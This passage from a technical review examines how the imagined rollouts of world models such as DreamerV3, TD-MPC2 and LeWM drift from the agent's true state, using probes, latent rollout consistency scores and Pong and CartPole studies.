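which is 0.06 m after 0.6 seconds and 1 m after 10 seconds. A study that stopped at 0.6 seconds would find a small error in a model that is useless for planning 10 seconds ahead.

Resources drift in jumps. If an imagined health counter has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it is right throughout 50 steps is

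$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

and over 15 steps it is 0.86. In real play, the next image would show the correct number. In imagination, the counter usually stays wrong. The average error could still look small, because most wrong counts would be off by only a point or two, so researchers should also report how often the count is exactly right.

### When a probe misreads imagined latents

A large $E_k$ may come from the probe rather than from an error in the model's imagined state. Researchers usually fit the probe to encoded latents, and the imagined latents may have drifted away from these, as with MuZero in MountainCar. Dreamer's dynamics loss makes such drift less likely, but it applies only to one-step predictions.

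To check, the researcher fits a second probe to the imagined latents at step $k$, using the true states at step $t+k$ as targets, and tests it on held-out episodes. If it succeeds where the first probe fails, the imagined latents still contain the agent's state in a different form. Because Dreamer's memory receives every action, this check needs a control probe that predicts the state from the starting latent and the actions since then. Otherwise, the second probe might succeed by computing the agent's movement from the starting state and actions stored in the latents.

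Even if the second probe succeeds, storing the state in a different form can still make Dreamer's reward predictions wrong. The reward head is trained on encoded latents but applied to imagined ones, so it can fail in the same way as the first probe.

DreamerV3 samples $z$ at every imagined step, so the same start and the same actions can lead to different rollouts. If half of the rollouts put the agent to the left of a wall and half to the right, their average may decode to a position inside the wall. Researchers should therefore decode each rollout separately and report the spread.

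### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced a score that needs no probe. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) compares the imagined latents with the encoded latents of the trajectory that really occurred under the same actions. Let $z_{e,H}$ be the encoded latent after $H$ steps of episode $e$, $\hat z_{e,H}$ the imagined one, and $\bar z_H$ the average encoded latent across episodes. They compute R² for each number in the latent and weight it by that number's variance, which simplifies to

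$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

An R² of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than guessing the average. One rollout started at the beginning of each of the 1,000 random-play episodes described earlier. For DreamerV3, the latents were averaged over 500 repeats of each rollout with different random samples.

The scores for CartPole after 10 steps were:

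| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Images, standard setup | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Images plus true velocity | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Single frame | – | 27.7% | 79.4% |
| Single frame plus true velocity | – | 79.5% | 99.3% |

After 30 steps, the state-trained versions scored 81.9%, 83.4% and 99.9%. DreamerV3's rollouts therefore lose some accuracy even without image inputs, and learning from images makes them much less accurate.

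Supplying the true velocity while encoding the start of the rollout raised the scores of TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that it had no effect on DreamerV3, but DreamerV3's 10-step score fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. They suggest that DreamerV3's velocity error arises because the velocity reaches the posterior but not the prior. A lower score would fit that explanation, since LRC compares the two.

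The paper gives the length of 30 steps as 0.6 seconds in one place and 0.3 seconds in another. The first figure is correct if each step lasts 0.02 seconds, as the paper states. Schmidt and colleagues also list CartPole at 50 steps per second, which is the same rate. DreamerV3's actor trains on 15 imagined steps, or 0.3 seconds of CartPole, so the score of 63.8% after 10 steps is within the range it trains on. A 30-step rollout is twice as long as any it trains on.

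Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also decoded imagined CartPole rollouts with the nonlinear probes they had fitted to encoded latents, which is the test of the agent's own state described above. For all three pixel-trained models, the decoded trajectory departed from the real one within 30 steps. The velocity errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider don't describe a second probe fitted to imagined latents, so part of this error could come from the probes decoding those latents incorrectly.

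The test uses random play, which may have lowered DreamerV3's scores because DreamerV3, like TD-MPC2, learned from its own play. On Reacher, LeWM's LRC after one second was 95.2% when Schmidt and colleagues trained it on random play similar to their test data, but 0.0% after training on LeWM's original data. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain DreamerV3's scores, though, because the state-trained version of DreamerV3 did well on the same test.

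The rollouts also start at the beginning of an episode, when DreamerV3 has little or no history from which to infer velocity. This matters less because most starting velocities were close to zero. Giving the model several real steps before each imagined rollout would remove the problem.

### High reward despite poor rollouts

An agent can play well with a model whose rollouts are poor. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 with a single frame and the true velocity scored 865 despite an LRC of only 5.0% after 30 steps, while LeWM with the same inputs scored 195 with an LRC of 94.4%. Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate evaluation, where pixel-trained DreamerV3 scored 899 on CartPole, although its one-second LRC averaged only 52.3% across the three tasks. Their world2vec models reached an LRC of 94–98% on CartPole but scored no more than 232.

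DreamerV3 doesn't need long, accurate rollouts while playing, because its actor chooses each action from a latent just corrected using a real image. It uses imagined rollouts only for training. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may also contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the dynamics. LeWM has neither network, so it must plan with its rollouts. Even an accurate 30-step rollout may not be enough, because it covers only 0.6 seconds and swinging the pole up takes much longer.

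One experiment used the true CartPole simulator in place of a learned model to test how reward, LRC and probe scores respond to different errors. At each decision, a planner tried 50 random action sequences in the simulator and chose the best. The experiment added noise of increasing size to one part of the system at a time.

When noise was added only to the predictions, LRC and reward fell together, but the probe scores stayed at a perfect 1 because the probes read the encoded latents, which the noise did not affect. A perfect probe score therefore does not show whether the model can predict the agent's movement.

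With noise in the encoder and exact predictions, the opposite happened. LRC collapsed, while the probe scores stayed high and the reward could stay high too. An imagined rollout can amplify a small error in the starting state. For the idealised pole described earlier, an angle error $\delta$ near the upright position grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\,\cosh\!\big(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\,\big)$$

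if the cart doesn't accelerate. For a pole 1 m long, the error is about 3.4 times as large after 0.6 seconds and about 260 times as large after 2 seconds. An initial error of 0.1° would become about 26°, even with a perfect model of the physics. Like MuZero, the planner avoids most of the damage by encoding the real situation again before each decision.

### High consistency without the agent's state

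Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider warn that a high LRC isn't sufficient either. A model can collapse, meaning it discards most of the differences between situations, and what remains may be easy to predict.

Reacher provides a simple example. The target stays still during an episode but is in a different place in each one. A latent that contained only the target's position could score 100% by copying itself at every step, without any information about the arm. A milder version is harder to notice. If 90% of the latent's variance concerns the target and the model predicts it perfectly, while 10% concerns the arm and the model predicts it no better than the average, the score is

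$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

Conversely, LRC can be low even when the model tracks the agent's body well, if most of the latent encodes a background that is hard to predict.

One version of world2vec comes close to the first case. When Schmidt and colleagues lengthened its training rollouts on CartPole from 1 step to 40, LRC after one second rose from 0.0% to 88.9%, but the probe's R² for the true state stayed below 0.4.

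An additional retrieval test, meant to detect collapse, places the correct future latent among 512 others and counts how often it is closest to the imagined latent. Guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time. DreamerV3 averaged 52.7% after one second. On CartPole, the world2vec models with an LRC of 94–98% found the correct latent in only 39–40% of cases. This test is harder to pass with collapsed latents, but a latent that recorded only Reacher's target could still pass, because the target differs from episode to episode. Only decoding the arm's angles would reveal that they were missing.

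### Errors in the body's physical state

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately Dreamer's world model, without an agent, predicts the controlled body's state over long rollouts. They trained DreamerV3's recurrent state-space model on randomly collected episodes from simple physical simulations, giving it the full simulator state instead of images. After receiving 10 real steps, the model had to predict the next 90 from the actions alone.

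Each task below simulates one moving body, and the action is a force or torque on it, so the predicted state describes only the controlled body. The table gives the mean squared error for Dreamer's model and three others. MoSim predicts rates of change, and Diffusion Forcing produces a sequence by gradually removing noise from it.

| Task | Dreamer's model | Transformer | MoSim | Diffusion Forcing |
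|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling cylinder | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| Ball circling on a string | 0.823 | 0.978 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |
| Steadily rotating body | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.000000127 | 0.0012 |
| Spinning top | 341.6 | 64.08 | 0.632 | 2.32 |

Dreamer's model had the largest error in three of the four tasks. The rotating body is the most informative task because its speed stays constant when no torque acts on it. However, MoSim had an advantage because Li and colleagues specified which of its inputs were positions and which were velocities.

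These errors are hard to interpret physically because they combine positions, orientations and velocities in a single number, and they can't be converted to R² without the spread of each variable. The error of 341.6 for the spinning top, for example, could come mostly from its angular velocity.

Li and colleagues also measured how the error changes with rollout length. MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially. The errors of the other three models, including Dreamer's, depended less on length. Li and colleagues suggest that these models gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and rely instead on the general dynamics they have learned. A flat error curve can therefore be a bad sign, because the error also stops growing when a model no longer represents where the body is and predicts its average position.

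The benchmark also includes Pong, Boxing, a robot arm and a maze. For these, the published error combines all state variables, so it doesn't separately measure how well the models predict the agent's own variables.

### Pong inside five world models

Pictures from Pong show two ways an imagined rollout can lose the agent's paddle. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and four other agents that learn from imagined play, then froze their world models. They had a separately trained policy play inside each model for 512 steps, choosing its actions from the generated images.

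The player's paddle disappears in the example from DIAMOND, the paddle fails to respond correctly to the actions in the one from STORM, and the ball disappears in the one from DreamerV3. Lu and colleagues chose these as representative failures and note that the same failure can occur in several models.

The DIAMOND result contrasts with Zhang's, in which probes recovered the paddle's position in Breakout from a different trained DIAMOND model with an R² of 1.0000. The games also differed, but the two results are compatible because a model can represent the paddle almost perfectly while it receives real frames and still lose it in a long rollout.

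Lu and colleagues judged the rollouts by eye and did not measure the paddle's position. They couldn't have compared the position with a recorded game step by step, because the policy reacted to the generated images and the two games soon differed. They also trained each agent only once, on the small amount of play that the Atari100K benchmark allows.

The study tested whether the frozen models were good enough to learn from by training a new policy entirely inside each one, then running it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. With DreamerV3's model, the new policy scored −20.9, compared with −5.5 for the original agent. The new policy was also worse in 23 of the 26 Atari games tested. The study suggests that the original agent succeeds because training keeps updating the model near the agent's current behaviour, so the model never has to work as a complete simulator. When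 the models were frozen at earlier stages and policy training continued, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected if this explanation is right, but Simulus, another of the five, did not.

Lu and colleagues then added a loss for the ball's pixels alone. With $m_p = 1$ for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 for the rest, it is

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p - \hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)}$$

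Dividing the loss by the number of ball pixels removes the bias towards large objects described earlier. In DreamerV3's rollouts, the ball then stayed visible and bounced off the player's paddle, and policies trained on images from the model averaged −13.4 instead of −19.2. STORM didn't improve. The same loss could use a mask of the paddle, but this wasn't tested, and the loss doesn't directly address a paddle that is visible but moves the wrong way.

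### Imagined plans as pictures, scores and sentences

Several other studies look at Dreamer's imagination without measuring the agent's imagined position. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV2 to collect food from two patches that become poorer and darker the longer the agent stays. They used 15 imagined steps in training, then let the model imagine 50 and decoded the latents into images. They describe the images as accurate, including the fading of the patch and the layout of the scene.

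Their evidence is a set of sample images from the beginning and end of imagined sequences. The pictures can show a plausible scene even if the agent is a few cells away from where the same actions would really have taken it. The imagined rewards would allow a better test. On the $n$th step inside a patch, the agent earns

$$r(n) = 30\,e^{-0.01n}$$

and outside it earns nothing. The predicted reward should therefore drop to zero exactly when the agent leaves, and 50 more steps inside should reduce it by about 39%. Comparing it with the real reward under the same actions would show whether the model knows when the agent is in the patch and how long it has been there.

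*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) uses a game in which the agent has to escape three predators. Its baseline is a version of DreamerV3 with Gaussian instead of categorical variables. A variant that kept two imagined states in parallel scored −8.79, compared with −9.21 for the baseline, where 0 is perfect. The improvement is smaller than the variation between training runs. It also concerns the predators, which switch at random between two strategies. Wong reports game scores, not errors in imagined positions.

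Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, added a translator to DreamerV3 that turns a sequence of latents into a natural-language description of what happens. They trained it on encoded latents, using correct descriptions that a simple program generated from the simulator's true states. They then applied it to imagined latents, before the agent acts. They report that in deterministic environments the descriptions accurately match what the agent goes on to do.

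This is evidence that imagined latents can remain readable to a network trained on encoded ones. By default, the translator's error also changes the world model, which could make it store whatever the descriptions mention. But the translations were about as good when Barker and Leonetti blocked this effect, which made the translator work like an ordinary probe. Sentences are a coarse measure, however, because a description of the agent reaching an object can be correct even if the imagined path there was wrong.

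### Training models to drift less

One remedy is to train on longer rollouts, so that the loss penalises errors that build up over many steps. When Schmidt and colleagues lengthened the training rollouts for the Gaussian version of world2vec from 1 step to 20, LRC after one second rose from 59.3% to 90.2% on Pendulum, from 61.5% to 98.7% on Reacher and from 0.0% to 86.4% on CartPole. But this doesn't guarantee that the latents contain the body's state, as the CartPole probe results above show.

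A probe loss targets that state directly. With $W$ for the weights of a linear probe, one could train the model on

$$L = L_{\text{model}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert s_{t+k} - W\hat z_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

Because the probe reads the imagined latents $\hat z$, this loss penalises the dynamics network when the probe can't accurately decode the body's state from them. A probe loss on encoded latents alone would mainly train the encoder. Both losses require the true state during training, which is available from a simulator but not from a screen recording.

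*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, the Flappy Bird study, reports less distribution drift in models trained with a probe loss, especially while the bird is flying between pipes. This is encouraging, but the model was neither Dreamer nor MuZero. Less drift also doesn't guarantee a smaller position error, since an imagined latent can resemble a typical encoded one and still encode the wrong height for the bird.
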